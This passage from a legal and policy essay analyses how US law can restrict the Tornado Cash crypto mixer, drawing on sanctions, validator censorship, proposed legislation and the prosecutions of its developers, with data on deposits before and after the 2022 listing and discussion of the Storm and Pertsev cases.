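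FinCEN could not have gone much further under section 311. The only prohibition it allows applies to accounts that American banks hold for foreign banks, and a pool has no bank account. A separate law allows FinCEN to ban transfers of money, and FinCEN used it against the exchange Bitzlato in January 2023, but that law requires a link to Russian illicit finance.

The mixer rule never took effect. On 5 October 2026 FinCEN (2026) announced it was withdrawing the proposal, along with another on transfers to wallets that people hold themselves. It cited the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda and a wish to make the rules "fit-for-purpose". It did not say it lacked the legal power to adopt the mixer rule, so a later administration could propose it again.

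### Kaspersky and TikTok

In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, from doing business with Americans, because it feared the Russian government could exploit the company's access to its customers' computers. The ban applied to Kaspersky, its affiliates and any firm that resold its products or built them into other products. New sales had to stop in July and updates at the end of September. People who already had the software could keep using it without penalty.

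The Commerce Department acted against Kaspersky under a 2019 executive order on foreign technology, which may not offer a way around *Van Loon*. The order covers the "use" of software, and its reach depends on who designed, developed or supplied the software, not on who controls it today. It could therefore seem to cover Tornado Cash, since two of the three founders were Russian and Commerce counts Russia as a foreign adversary. But the order rests on IEEPA, so a transaction it forbids must still involve property in which a foreigner has an interest. Kaspersky's licences and copyrights easily met that requirement, while an American's deposit of her own Ether in an ownerless pool might not.

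The ban also relied on the software's need for updates, whereas an immutable pool doesn't need updates and can't receive them. Antivirus software soon loses most of its value without updates, because new viruses keep appearing. In September 2024, Kaspersky even used its update system to replace its program on American customers' computers with another company's product.

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that banned app stores and internet hosting companies from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it by 19 January 2025. The law did not penalise users, but a company that broke it risked a fine of up to $5,000 for each user who got the app through that company. TikTok had 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was $850 billion.

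In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and accepted that the government had good reason to stop China from collecting so many Americans' data. Apple and Google removed the app that weekend. On 20 January, President Trump ordered his officials not to enforce the law for 75 days, but the companies did not restore the app until mid-February. Trump extended the delay several times, until ByteDance completed a deal for the American business in January 2026.

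Congress could pass a similar law about mixers without amending IEEPA, but the wording would have to differ, because the TikTok law applies to an app that a company under a foreign adversary's control "operates", and nobody operates a pool. The justices also stressed that their ruling was narrow, and much of their reasoning concerned China's ability to give ByteDance orders. Congress would need a different justification for banning software that nobody controls, and preventing North Korean money laundering would probably be enough.

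Tornado Cash has counterparts to the app stores. Most people reach the pools through a wallet that a company maintains, a website that someone hosts, and a business that relays the wallet's instructions to Ethereum. Anyone with enough technical skill can do without all three, but few people have it.

### Koning's proposal to penalise users and relayers

J.P. Koning, who came up with the assassin's robot, thinks OFAC should leave the code alone and pursue the people who use it. He argues on Moneyness that North Korean hackers are known to launder money through Tornado Cash and that every other deposit makes their money harder to trace, so each depositor is providing North Korea with a financial service, even if her own coins are clean and she means no harm. Under his proposal, OFAC would warn foreigners that it may sanction them if their funds mix with North Korea's, and would threaten Americans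 with fines, perhaps of $10,000. Relayers would face the same threats. Koning accepts that the pools would keep running, but he expects most people to stop using them.

The proposal works best when applied to relayers. A relayer submits other people's withdrawals for a fee, which is a service by any definition. But a relayer can't tell which withdrawals are the hackers', because the zero-knowledge proof hides the deposit behind each one. It could refuse to pay out to blacklisted addresses, but a hacker can create a new address in seconds, so in practice a relayer that wanted to be sure of never serving North Korea would have to close.

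The case against ordinary depositors is weaker. Providing a service *to* someone normally means dealing with him or acting on his behalf, and a depositor does neither. A commuter who boards a crowded train makes it easier for a pickpocket to disappear, but she doesn't provide him with a service. Koning says his plan is consistent with *Van Loon* because it targets people rather than contracts. The plan does target people, but OFAC would still be acting under IEEPA, so it would still have trouble finding a foreign interest in a user's own coins.

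Koning also treats all Tornado Cash users as a single crowd, although each pool has its own crowd. In the part of the 2022 theft that the government traced, the hackers deposited 100 ETH at a time. Someone who deposits 0.1 ETH in the smallest pool does not help hide them, because nobody could confuse her withdrawal with theirs. Penalties that applied only to the pools the hackers use would be fairer and nearly as effective.

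A reader commenting on Koning's post raised the harder case of Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides the parties and the amount in every payment. The reader's argument was that if giving cover to criminals is an offence, everyone who uses Monero is guilty, so the rule amounts to a ban on the currency. Koning replied that OFAC has dealt with Monero by listing individual users and three of their addresses, which he suspected was not much use.

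In the same discussion, Koning welcomed Privacy Pools, a mixer design that avoids much of this difficulty. A user chooses a set of deposits that someone has compiled to exclude those of known thieves, then proves that her withdrawal comes from that set without revealing which deposit is hers. OFAC could then penalise people who compile sets carelessly and leave other users alone. However, nobody can add this feature to the existing Tornado Cash pools, so it would only help if users moved to new ones.

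### What happened to deposits after August 2022

Koning's plan relies on fear of the law to keep people away from software that still works. The 2022 listing tested this. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues examined the four Ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023 in *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (2024), a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Average weekly deposits fell 74% after the listing, from 1,184 to 307, and withdrawals fell 69%. New addresses making deposits fell from about 297 a week to about 70. The TORN token lost about 60% of its market value within days.

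This before-and-after comparison has no similar unsanctioned mixer as a control. Cryptocurrency prices had also crashed a few months earlier, which could explain part of the decline. But the decline came abruptly in the week of the listing, so the sanctions probably caused most of it.

Other measurements also show a decline. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) reports that daily deposits fell by about 83% in the first eight weeks. In that period, 487 addresses still deposited around 47,000 ETH, then worth $62.6 million. The average was nearly 97 ETH per address, so not all the remaining users were making small private donations.

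Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, extended the comparison to Tornado Cash's pools on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, and followed all three until June 2025. They report that activity on each fell by more than 90% within a month. The similar fall on BNB Smart Chain, which has weaker ties to American companies, suggests that the sanctions also affected many people whom OFAC could not punish.

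Their average of more than 3,800 Ethereum deposits a week before the sanctions needs correcting. Over the 135 weeks from January 2020, that would come to more than 500,000 deposits, but their own table counts only about 202,000 up to June 2025. The figure must describe a busy period, and the New York study's 1,184 a week is a much better average.

The two studies also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues found that balances dropped at first and recovered during 2023, and that three of the four pools held more on average after the listing than before it. This comparison overstates the recovery, because the earlier average includes months in 2020 when the pools had just opened. Cristodaro and colleagues say that the Ethereum pools, which once held over 200,000 ETH, lost more than two-thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking. This claim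 also conflicts with their table, in which deposits minus withdrawals come to about 148,000 ETH in June 2025, roughly a quarter below 200,000.

The sanctions therefore cut traffic much more than they cut the number of deposits waiting in the pools. Because the waiting deposits hide people, the hackers lost less cover than the fall in traffic suggests. How much less is uncertain, because some old deposits may belong to people who have lost their notes and will never withdraw.

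Several private decisions drove users away. The main website went offline, some exchanges blocked transactions with the listed addresses, and wallet makers disabled access or displayed warnings. Cristodaro and colleagues add that well-known developers publicly distanced themselves from the project. These decisions worked like the TikTok law, except that most of the businesses acted out of caution, without a specific order.

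Keeping North Korea out was harder. In March 2024 Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, reported that North Korea's Lazarus Group had gone back to Tornado Cash. The group had been using Sinbad, a mixer that had operators and servers, unlike Tornado Cash's pools, until authorities seized it four months earlier.

### Use since the delisting

Cristodaro and colleagues found no recovery in the three months after OFAC delisted Tornado Cash in March 2025, and concluded, prematurely, that users' confidence is difficult to restore once lost. L2BEAT's 30-day count from October 2026 averages nearly 2,100 deposits a week, well above the average before the sanctions, even excluding the few deposits in other currencies. One month's figures do not establish a trend or show who the users are, but they are evidence against permanent damage.

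Use of Tornado Cash began to rise while the sanctions were still in force, according to Axios' *Sanctions have slowed Tornado Cash, but usage is rising* (2024). It seems that a ban on using immutable software can suppress use for a couple of years, but that people return when the threat of enforcement fades. A government that relied on such a ban would have to keep enforcing it.

### Whether smart contracts need validators

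So far the bans have concerned people who choose to use the pools or help others reach them. Validators and block builders matter more than these people, despite Willett's remark that smart contracts "do not require validators".

A withdrawal on Ethereum actually goes through these steps:

1. Carla's wallet signs a message to the pool and broadcasts it.
2. A block builder runs the pool's code to see what the message would do, then decides whether to include it in a block.
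3. A relay passes the builder's block to a validator. (Relays have nothing to do with Tornado Cash's relayers.)
4. The validator, whom the network picks at random every 12 seconds, chooses among the blocks on offer and signs one, usually without seeing the transactions inside.
5. Other validators run the same code again, check that they get the same result and vote to accept the block.

The pool's code does nothing until other people's computers run it, and those people charge a fee. Willett's own opinion describes validators as the people who execute transactions, and it notes that using a smart contract costs gas "like all other transactions". He is right that a smart contract has no private key and that no validator is in charge of it, but he is wrong that it can do without validators.

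The mistake does not undermine the ruling on property. If all the taxi drivers in a town refused to take anyone to a particular house, they still would not own it. The validators are in a similar position, since no single one can exclude Carla and none has a legal right to. But enough validators acting together could stop the pools.

### How long a partial boycott delays a transaction

After the listing, many builders and relays began leaving out Tornado Cash transactions. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Over 51% of blocks validated on the Ethereum chain are censored* recorded that by 14 October 2022, more than half of a day's blocks came through relays that filtered out these transactions. The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%* reported that the share of compliant blocks peaked at around 80% in November 2022 and later fell to 27%.

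These figures sound as though the ban nearly succeeded, but a transaction that one validator leaves out can go into the next willing validator's block. If a share *c* of blocks excludes it, and each block is independent of the last, it waits for 1/(1 − *c*) blocks on average. With a new block every 12 seconds, the waits are as follows:

| Share of blocks that exclude the transaction | Average wait |
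|---|---|
| 0% | 12 seconds |
| 50% | 24 seconds |
| 80% | 1 minute |
| 90% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 20 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 100% | For ever |

Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin estimated the same delay of about a minute for 80%, according to Blockworks' *Is Ethereum Censorship a Concern Post-Merge?*. *SoK* (2022), a survey of the field, found that observed delays were shorter, with a median of 14.93 seconds for sanctioned transactions and 8.87 seconds for others.

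The filters also missed some sanctioned transactions. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that four relays that had announced they would comply with the sanctions together let through 2,787 blocks containing sanctioned transactions between September 2022 and March 2023. *SoK* found that these relays were slow to update their filters when OFAC added new addresses in November 2022.

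Compliance rose again in August 2023, this time because Judge Pitman upheld the sanctions. Brownworth and colleagues found that after the ruling, builders responsible for 89% of blocks stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. Many builders had apparently doubted whether the sanctions were lawful or applied to them. From then on, Titan Builder, a company that made about a tenth of all blocks, processed nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that the large builders handled. Brownworth and colleagues rightly call this "precarious", because the pools' users depended heavily on one business. But as long as Titan kept including their transactions, users typically waited only a couple of minutes.

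Validators changed their behaviour less than builders did. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a summary by two of the New York study's authors, reports that some large validators never signed a block containing a Tornado Cash transaction, while the two largest regularly signed such blocks. A validator can easily refuse these transactions, because it can see who built a block and avoid builders who include them.

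The study suggests that validators who accepted blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions were acting on principle, because those blocks paid lower fees on average than others. But a validator who always takes the highest bid, without considering sanctions, will sometimes sign such a block too. To show that validators acted on principle, the study would have to find some who turned down a better-paying block without these transactions, and average fees cannot show that. The difference matters for policy, since indifferent validators would probably obey a clear law, while committed ones might move abroad.

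### Refusing other people's blocks

Validators could also refuse to vote for any block containing a transaction they leave out of their own blocks. Web3 Is Going Just Great explains that if a majority did this, such blocks could no longer join the chain. Martin Köppelmann, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Gnosis, likewise warned in an October 2022 tweet that the censoring validators would eventually form a "100% censoring chain". Haig quotes the tweet in *'Sad Milestone in Censorship' Puts Pressure on Flashbots and MEV Players*.

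In that case the last row of the table would apply, and the pools would be frozen for everybody. No validators appear to have tried this. Ethereum has roughly 7,500 nodes, the computers that keep copies of the chain, and Brownworth and colleagues observed no effort among them to reject blocks because of Tornado Cash.

A government that wanted this result would need power over more than half of the validators' combined stake, the Ether that they lock up as security. The two largest validators in the New York study accounted for 40% of blocks, so the government might need to persuade only a few businesses. But other users could respond by moving to a version of the chain on which the censoring validators lose their stakes, which Buterin said in August 2022 that he would favour. Each side would risk losing its own money if most exchanges and users followed the other.

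### The fork of 2016

Ethereum's participants have overridden a smart contract once before. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a bug in The DAO, an Ethereum investment fund unrelated to Tornado Cash's DAO. Nobody could change the fund's code, and the attacker moved about 3.6 million ETH, then worth around $50 million, into an account that the fund's rules locked for several weeks.

The developers first proposed a boycott in which miners, who did the work that validators do today, would refuse any transaction that took money out of the fund. Researchers then noticed that a miner has to run a transaction's code to find out whether it touches a forbidden account, and can't charge for the work if it then rejects the transaction. The developers dropped the plan because an attacker could overload the network for free with long computations that ended in a forbidden step. A compulsory boycott of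 the pools would have to deal with the same weakness, because users can reach a pool indirectly, through another contract.

On 20 July 2016 most participants instead installed new software that moved the fund's Ether to a contract from which investors could claim refunds. This is called a hard fork, because anyone who keeps the old software ends up on a separate chain. Some people kept the old software on principle, and their chain still exists as Ethereum Classic.

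Ethereum's 2016 fork shows that "immutable" means immutable under the network's current rules. A fork would be much harder to repeat against Tornado Cash. In 2016 the participants knew which coins the attacker had taken and who should get them back, which is the information a mixer hides. Many of them had also invested in the fund that was attacked. A fork could empty or freeze a whole Tornado Cash pool, but it could not pick out North Korea's share, so every innocent depositor in the pool would lose their money too. People all over the world would also have to install new software because one government wanted them to.

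### FOCIL

Ethereum's developers are trying to make boycotts harder. Their main proposal, FOCIL (fork-choice enforced inclusion lists), is due in Hegotá, the upgrade after next. According to the Ethereum website's page on Hegotá, the upgrade is expected in the second quarter of 2027, but the developers have not confirmed the date.

Under FOCIL, a randomly chosen committee of validators sends out lists of waiting transactions before each block. The builder has to include the listed transactions, and other validators vote against the block if it leaves them out. One willing committee member is enough to get Carla's withdrawal onto a list. The committee has 16 members in the current proposal. If nine validators in ten refused to list her transaction, a committee would still have at least one willing member about 80% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

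The exception, as *Multiple Proposer Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2025) explains, is that a builder can leave out listed transactions if the block is already full. A determined builder could therefore fill its blocks to keep Carla's transactions out, and this may not cost much. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) estimates from transactions in late 2025 that keeping a typical transaction out for two minutes under FOCIL would take about €15 in bribes. The paper proposes a different system that would raise this to about €141. Carla could also make her transaction more expensive to exclude by offering a higher fee.

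American builders can currently obey a sanction by skipping a transaction, with little effect on the network. Under FOCIL, they would have to include the transaction, pay to fill their blocks, or stop building. A court would be unlikely to accept the network's rules as an excuse for breaking the law, so some builders might leave the business or the country. FOCIL would not work if a majority of validators refused to enforce its inclusion lists, because it depends on their votes.

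### Bills in Congress

Willett suggested in *Van Loon* that "perhaps Congress will update IEEPA" to cover technologies like mixers. Congress does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. The bills that came closest predate his ruling:

| Bill | Introduced | What it would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Asset Anti-Money Laundering Act | 2022, again in 2023 | Barred financial institutions from dealing with mixers and made validators follow money-laundering rules |
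| Crypto-Asset National Security Enhancement and Enforcement Act | July 2023 | Made whoever controls a decentralised finance service follow those rules, or its large investors if nobody does |
| Terrorism Financing Prevention Act | December 2023 | Extended sanctions to foreigners who help terrorist groups move digital assets |
| Blockchain Integrity Act | May 2024 | Barred financial institutions for two years from accepting money that had passed through a mixer |

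All four bills died when that Congress ended in January 2025. None would have let the President block a program that nobody owns. The Blockchain Integrity Act came closest to a workable ban because it applied to banks and exchanges, which the government can identify and fine, regardless of who controlled the mixer. The second bill's investor rule was less promising. It would have required anyone who invested more than $25 million in a project to check its customers, which they could not have done if the contracts were already immutable.

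Requiring validators to follow anti-money-laundering rules would be the most drastic change. Those rules assume a business knows its customers, but a validator sees only addresses. American validators could do little to comply except leave out most transactions or shut down. Validators abroad would keep processing the pools' transactions.

Since the ruling, Congress has paid more attention to how to regulate cryptocurrency markets and whether to protect developers from prosecution. The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, which the House passed in July 2025, mainly divides responsibility for those markets between two regulators. The House's version would not have extended IEEPA to ownerless code.

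A law that responded to Willett could be short and would not need the word "property". It could forbid Americans to deposit money at, or withdraw it from, any blockchain address on a list kept by the Treasury. Congress would have to make an exception for people who receive money they didn't ask for, and should let users who deposited money before the ban withdraw it.

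## Criminal liability of developers who gave up control

A government can prosecute the people who wrote a program as well as ban its use. Of Tornado Cash's three founders, Roman Storm has stood trial in New York and Alexey Pertsev in the Netherlands, while American prosecutors still want Roman Semenov. After May 2020, none of the three could stop a withdrawal from the main pools. This is a limited defence, because the charge on which a jury convicted Storm does not require control over anyone's money.

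### The three charges against Storm

Prosecutors charged Storm with three conspiracies. A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, and the agreement can be unspoken. Prosecutors had to show that he knowingly joined one, but not that he laundered any money himself.

| Charge | What Storm allegedly agreed to do | Maximum sentence | Jury's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money laundering | Carry out transactions with money he knew came from crime, knowing they would hide its source | 20 years | No verdict |
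| Unlicensed money transmission | Run at least part of a business that moved money he knew came from crime | 5 years | Guilty |
| Sanctions violations | Wilfully deal in the Lazarus Group's property or provide it with services | 20 years | No verdict |

*Van Loon* did not dispose of the sanctions charge, because the Lazarus Group's stolen Ether was blocked property even if the pool was not.

Section 1960 of the federal criminal code punishes anyone who knowingly runs, manages or owns all or part of an "unlicensed money transmitting business". A business can count as unlicensed if it lacks a state licence, has not registered with FinCEN, or moves money that the defendant knows is linked to crime. Because of the third ground, a business with every licence could still commit the offence.

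Before the indictment, lawyers mostly assumed that the developers of a mixer like Tornado Cash did not have to register. FinCEN's 2019 guidance required registration from firms that accept customers' money and pass it on, but not from firms that only supply anonymising software. Foley's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers* describes a "general market view" that platforms which never hold customers' money were exempt. Storm's first defence relied on this view. According to DLA Piper (2024), he argued that users kept "total independent control" over their funds and that Tornado Cash charged no fee for moving them.

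Judge Failla rejected the argument in September 2024. She held that a defendant need only play some role in facilitating and transferring funds, according to Fenwick's *Crypto Litigation and Enforcement*. At a later hearing, she said of a control requirement that "this court is not going to read it in", L33tz reported in *Roman Storm Should Not Be Acquitted, Government Says*.

Coin Center objected that the duty to register comes from FinCEN's regulations, so Failla should have interpreted those as well as the statute. This is a good objection to a charge of failing to register, but Coin Center accepted that the charge of knowingly moving criminal money does not depend on the regulations. In May 2025 prosecutors dropped the registration charge and kept the other (Steptoe, *DOJ Trims Charges in Tornado Cash Case*, 2025). Failla then barred Storm from mentioning FinCEN to the jury. She also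 warned prosecutors that they were "walking a really fine line".

The Second Circuit, whose rulings bind Failla, has also read section 1960 broadly. Mondaq's *Second Circuit Affirms Broad Interpretation of Federal Money Transmitter Laws* describes the case of Goklu, who traded about $130,000 in bitcoin with an undercover agent and continued after the agent told him it came from drug trafficking. But Goklu handled the money in person, so his case leaves open whether someone who only builds and maintains software transmits money.

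### What the jury heard

The prosecution concentrated on what the founders kept doing after they gave up control of the pools. They paid for infrastructure, advertised anonymous transactions and eventually cashed out more than $12 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*. According to *Tornado Cash Charges Set Stage for Clash Over Control*, the website mattered because many people reached the pools through it, and Storm and Semenov paid to host it and allegedly "exercised control" over it even though they no longer governed Tornado Cash.

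Prosecutors used the relayers to argue that Tornado Cash was a business. From 2022, official relayers had to stake TORN, which the founders also held, so the founders could profit if more people used the mixer. Judge Failla had already found this persuasive when she refused to dismiss the case. According to CoinDesk, she said that Tornado Cash was not "an altruistic venture" and pointed to the relayers, the tokens and a venture capital fund that had allegedly invested in return for future profits.

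The evidence about Storm's knowledge was strong. Prosecutors said he knew of many thefts whose proceeds, more than $1 billion in all, had gone through the mixer. The most damaging was the Lazarus Group's theft of March 2022. After the US government publicly identified the thieves and listed their main Ethereum address, the founders made their website refuse deposits from it. The thieves then moved the Ether to a new address before depositing it. Prosecutors argued that the founders knew the filter was easy to get round and kept the service going anyway.

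Storm's lawyers did not dispute that he learned about criminal use, but argued that he had built a neutral tool and had no agreement with any criminal. Mayer Brown reports that they compared the tool to a VPN, an encrypted messaging app and a hammer, and pointed to the developers' efforts to block users from certain places. They also said that most of the money had no link to crime, and that Storm could not control the pools when thieves used them.

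### The verdict and the disputes since

On 6 August 2025, after a four-week trial and nearly a week of deliberation, the jury convicted Storm of the money transmission conspiracy. It could not agree on the other two counts.

Jurors do not explain their verdicts, but Mayer Brown infers that they were unpersuaded by Storm's argument that he lacked control over who used the platform. However, Failla had ruled that the money transmission offence did not require control over the funds, so a juror could have accepted everything Storm said about the pools and still convicted him. A likelier explanation for the split is that knowledge carried more weight on the money transmission count. The other two counts required the jury to find that Storm joined a plan to hide criminal money or to break sanctions, and at least one juror may have thought that he merely tolerated what criminals did.

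Failla herself doubted that the conviction would last, saying that "the stability of the verdict is very much in play", according to DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026). On 30 September 2025 Storm asked her to acquit him on all three counts, arguing that no reasonable jury could convict on the evidence. One of his arguments is that the version of section 1960 about criminal money applies only to businesses that have registered with FinCEN. The government answers that this would be absurd, because a business could then move unlimited criminal money as long as it failed to register. The government's argument is stronger, since the statute lists the three versions as alternatives.

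The harder question is whether the Tornado Cash business that Storm helped run transferred anyone's money. Storm says that the user's own wallet makes the transfer. Prosecutors reply that withdrawals are "performed exclusively by Tornado Cash". They are right that the user's wallet does not make the payment, but the payment comes from the pool, which Storm did not run.

A company that sells rafting trips is in the transport business, even though the river moves its customers and the company can't turn the river off. Similarly, people who provided a website and organised relayers might be in the business of moving money, even though the pools moved it. This theory doesn't clearly extend to people who sent transactions straight to the pools. They were not obviously Storm's customers, just as someone who launches her own raft is not a customer of the rafting company.

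Prosecutors told the court in March 2026 that they wanted to retry Storm on the two undecided counts. Failla heard argument on Storm's motion in April, and on 25 August she set the retrial for 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). The motion is still pending, and Storm has not been sentenced.

Prosecutors have since relied on a September 2026 ruling in the appeal over Bitcoin Fog, an older mixer. That ruling concerned venue, or where prosecutors may bring a case. It may help them defend bringing the case in New York against a man who lived in Washington state, but it has no bearing on whether a developer without control transmits money.

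### Pertsev's conviction in the Netherlands

A Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering on 14 May 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* puts the amount laundered at $2.2 billion and adds that the court seized €1.9 million in cryptocurrency and a Porsche.

Pertsev argued, as Storm later did, that the pools ran by themselves and that he could not stop them. The Dutch judges thought this made his position worse, because the mixer worked exactly as he and his partners had designed it, which made the developers responsible for what it did. They said he should have built in a way to act against abuse if he wanted one. Judge Henrieke Slaar said Tornado Cash was "by its nature and design, a tool intended for criminals".

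The description of the mixer is hard to defend. Like cash, a mixer with no checks is convenient for thieves. But L33tz, whose article leans towards Storm, cites a finding that about 10% of the money in Tornado Cash was illicit. Even if the true share were several times higher, many people used the mixer for other reasons, including the man who donated to Ukraine.

The reasoning about design does not depend on that description. Dutch law also made the prosecution's task easier than American law would have, because it treats knowingly accepting a considerable chance of a result as intent. A developer who releases a mixer expecting some thieves to use it is at greater risk of conviction under that standard than under a law that requires him to join a plan.

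Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 the Dutch authorities released him from prison with an electronic tag so that he could prepare his case. No decision in the appeal appears to have been reported. In April 2026 Crypto Valley Journal reported that his lawyer was considering arguments from the Fifth Circuit's ruling. That ruling is unlikely to help him much, because it concerns the meaning of "property" in an American statute, whereas his case concerns what he did.

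### Samourai Wallet and Bitcoin Fog

Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, the defendants in another American case, developed Samourai Wallet, a Bitcoin wallet with a built-in mixer called Whirlpool. Users kept their own private keys, so Rodriguez and Hill could not take their coins. But the two men ran the central server that Whirlpool needed to match users with one another. When the authorities seized Samourai's servers in April 2024, the mixing stopped.

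Rodriguez and Hill pleaded guilty in July 2025 to conspiring to run a business that knowingly transmitted criminal money. In November a New York judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison and Hill to four. Their own messages had weakened their defence. Rodriguez had described mixing as "money laundering for bitcoin", and Hill had recommended Whirlpool on a darknet forum to someone who wanted to clean dirty coins.

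According to L33tz, FinCEN's staff had privately told prosecutors that Samourai's lack of custody "would strongly suggest" that it did not have to register as a money services business, a view that favoured the defence. Because the developers pleaded guilty, an appeals court will probably never decide whether they transmitted money.

Roman Sterlingov's case was more conventional because his mixer, Bitcoin Fog, took custody of its customers' coins. A jury convicted him in 2024 of running it, and the judge sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison. The Rage reported that, according to the government, the mixer had processed about $336 million, including $78 million connected with darknet markets.

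| Mixer | Who could take or redirect users' money | What the defendants still ran | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Fog | The operator | The whole service | Sterlingov convicted, 12.5 years |
| Samourai Wallet | Only the user | The server that matched users | Guilty pleas, five and four years |
| Tornado Cash | Only the user, once the pools were immutable | The website and other services around the pools | Storm convicted on one count of three; Pertsev sentenced to 64 months |

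None of these defendants simply published a program and left. To see how the law would apply to someone who did, suppose that Anna deploys her mixer, transfers control of it to the zero address and never touches it again. She runs no website and keeps no tokens. A year later, thieves launder $50 million through the mixer.

### Continuing control of some part

A court could blame a developer for the parts of the software she still runs. This fault is the easiest to justify, because she would only have to stop doing something she is able to stop. The reasoning fits the makers of Samourai Wallet well, since they could have ended the mixing by turning off a server. It fits Storm less well, because taking down the website and no longer paying for infrastructure would have inconvenienced the thieves but not stopped them. The Lazarus Group has enough technical skill to use the pools directly.

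This theory does not reach Anna, who controls nothing. It also rewards developers for giving up control, as Koning complained of *Van Loon*.

Governance tokens make the boundary less clear. Suppose Anna had kept a tenth of her mixer's tokens and collected fees on them. Section 1960 covers people who own part of a business, so prosecutors could argue that she had never really left. That argument would be fair if she had also kept voting on how to attract customers. It would be weak if she had just bought a few tokens and forgotten about them, because owning a token is not the same as owning a share in a business.

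### Knowing help

Prosecutors put most weight on what Storm knew. American courts have long been cautious about punishing people for supplying goods they know a criminal will misuse. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court held that selling sugar and yeast to an illegal distiller does not by itself make the seller part of the distiller's conspiracy. But in 1943 the Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug company that had for years sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed and offered him bulk discounts. The justices relied on the nature of the goods, the quantities and the way the company had encouraged the sales.

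Storm falls somewhere between the two sellers. Like sugar, his software had lawful uses, and he didn't deal directly with any criminal. But he kept providing a service for years, had a financial stake in its growth, and knew about specific thefts, not just that thieves existed.

In April 2026 Storm's lawyers told Judge Failla about a new Supreme Court ruling on Cox, an internet provider. The Block reports that the justices refused to hold Cox responsible for customers who pirated music over its service. Prosecutors replied that the cases were not comparable, according to Inner City Press (2026). The ruling concerned copyright, and its reasoning would help Storm more on the money laundering count, where the issue is whether he joined a plan, than on the Section 1960 count, which he lost. Section 1960 expressly makes it a crime to run a business that moves money the operator knows is criminal,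 so knowledge matters there in a way it did not for Cox.

Anna's defence depends on timing. Her help ended when she deployed the pool, before any theft had happened. If she reads about the $50 million in the news a year later, she learns of the theft but gives no further help. She would lose this defence if, after learning who was using her mixer, she fixed the website others had built for it or wrote a guide for users.

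### The release itself

That leaves the possibility that releasing the software was the crime, in which case losing control afterwards is no defence. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. It spread much faster than he had intended. He and a friend sent out instructions for killing it, but the network was so congested that the instructions arrived too late. In 1991 the Second Circuit upheld his conviction. Prosecutors had to prove that he meant to enter other people's computers without authority, but not that he meant to damage them.

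Morris was therefore held liable for what his program did after he could no longer stop it. But his program broke into computers by itself, whereas Anna's pool does nothing until a user sends it a transaction. To convict Anna, a court has to hold her responsible for other people's decisions, so her state of mind becomes crucial.

If thieves asked a developer for a mixer and she built it for them, she would be guilty of conspiracy, even if she later destroyed her key. American law treats a conspirator as part of the plan until she does something to withdraw from it, and giving up the power to stop a scheme hardly counts as withdrawing. If she only expected that some thieves would eventually use the mixer, as they do every privacy tool, American conspiracy law would probably not apply to her. The reasoning in Pertsev's case might still make her liable, because the Dutch court blamed him for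 how he had designed the mixer and not merely for running a website.

The American result is better. Almost anyone who releases a useful tool for hiding information can foresee that criminals will use it, so if foresight were enough for liability, people who write encryption software would be criminals. Punishing a release only when the developer intends to help with crime avoids that problem, and it still leaves a developer liable for destroying the key to put a criminal service beyond the reach of the police. A legislature that wants to go further could regulate what developers must build into software before releasing it, so that they would at least know in advance what to do.

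### Two objections from developers

Programmers fear that cases like Storm's will discourage people from working on open-source software. Defenders of the prosecution can answer that section 1960 requires a business and knowledge of criminal money, which most programmers never have. That is true of someone who writes a spreadsheet program, but it is less reassuring to someone who maintains a popular privacy tool, because journalists and tracing firms will eventually tell her that thieves use it. If fixing a bug after that counted as helping to run the business, she would have to stop maintaining the tool for her honest users as soon as she learned that thieves used it.

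Prosecutors have made this worse by being vague about the limits. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that at the April 2026 hearing, one prosecutor implied that even people whose money had mixed with criminals' money in the pools might be liable. Yet Chainalysis, the tracing firm that helped build the case against Storm, ran a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022 and earned fees from it. Storm calls this a double standard. A relayer takes a more direct part in withdrawals than a developer does, but it cannot tell whose money it is handling, and prosecutors would have to show that Chainalysis knew it was moving criminal funds.

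A sensible rule would hold developers criminally liable only if they knew about particular criminal transactions and provided a continuing service that helped carry them out. This would protect a volunteer who fixes an error in the cryptography. Storm might still be convicted, since prosecutors say he knew about the Lazarus Group's deposits while they were happening.

Storm's lawyers also object in their acquittal motion that failing to prevent a crime is different from agreeing to assist it. Criminal law generally does not punish people for failing to act, but there are exceptions for those who create a danger. In a 1983 English case, a squatter named James Miller fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress on fire and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his arson conviction because he had started the fire and then done nothing about it.

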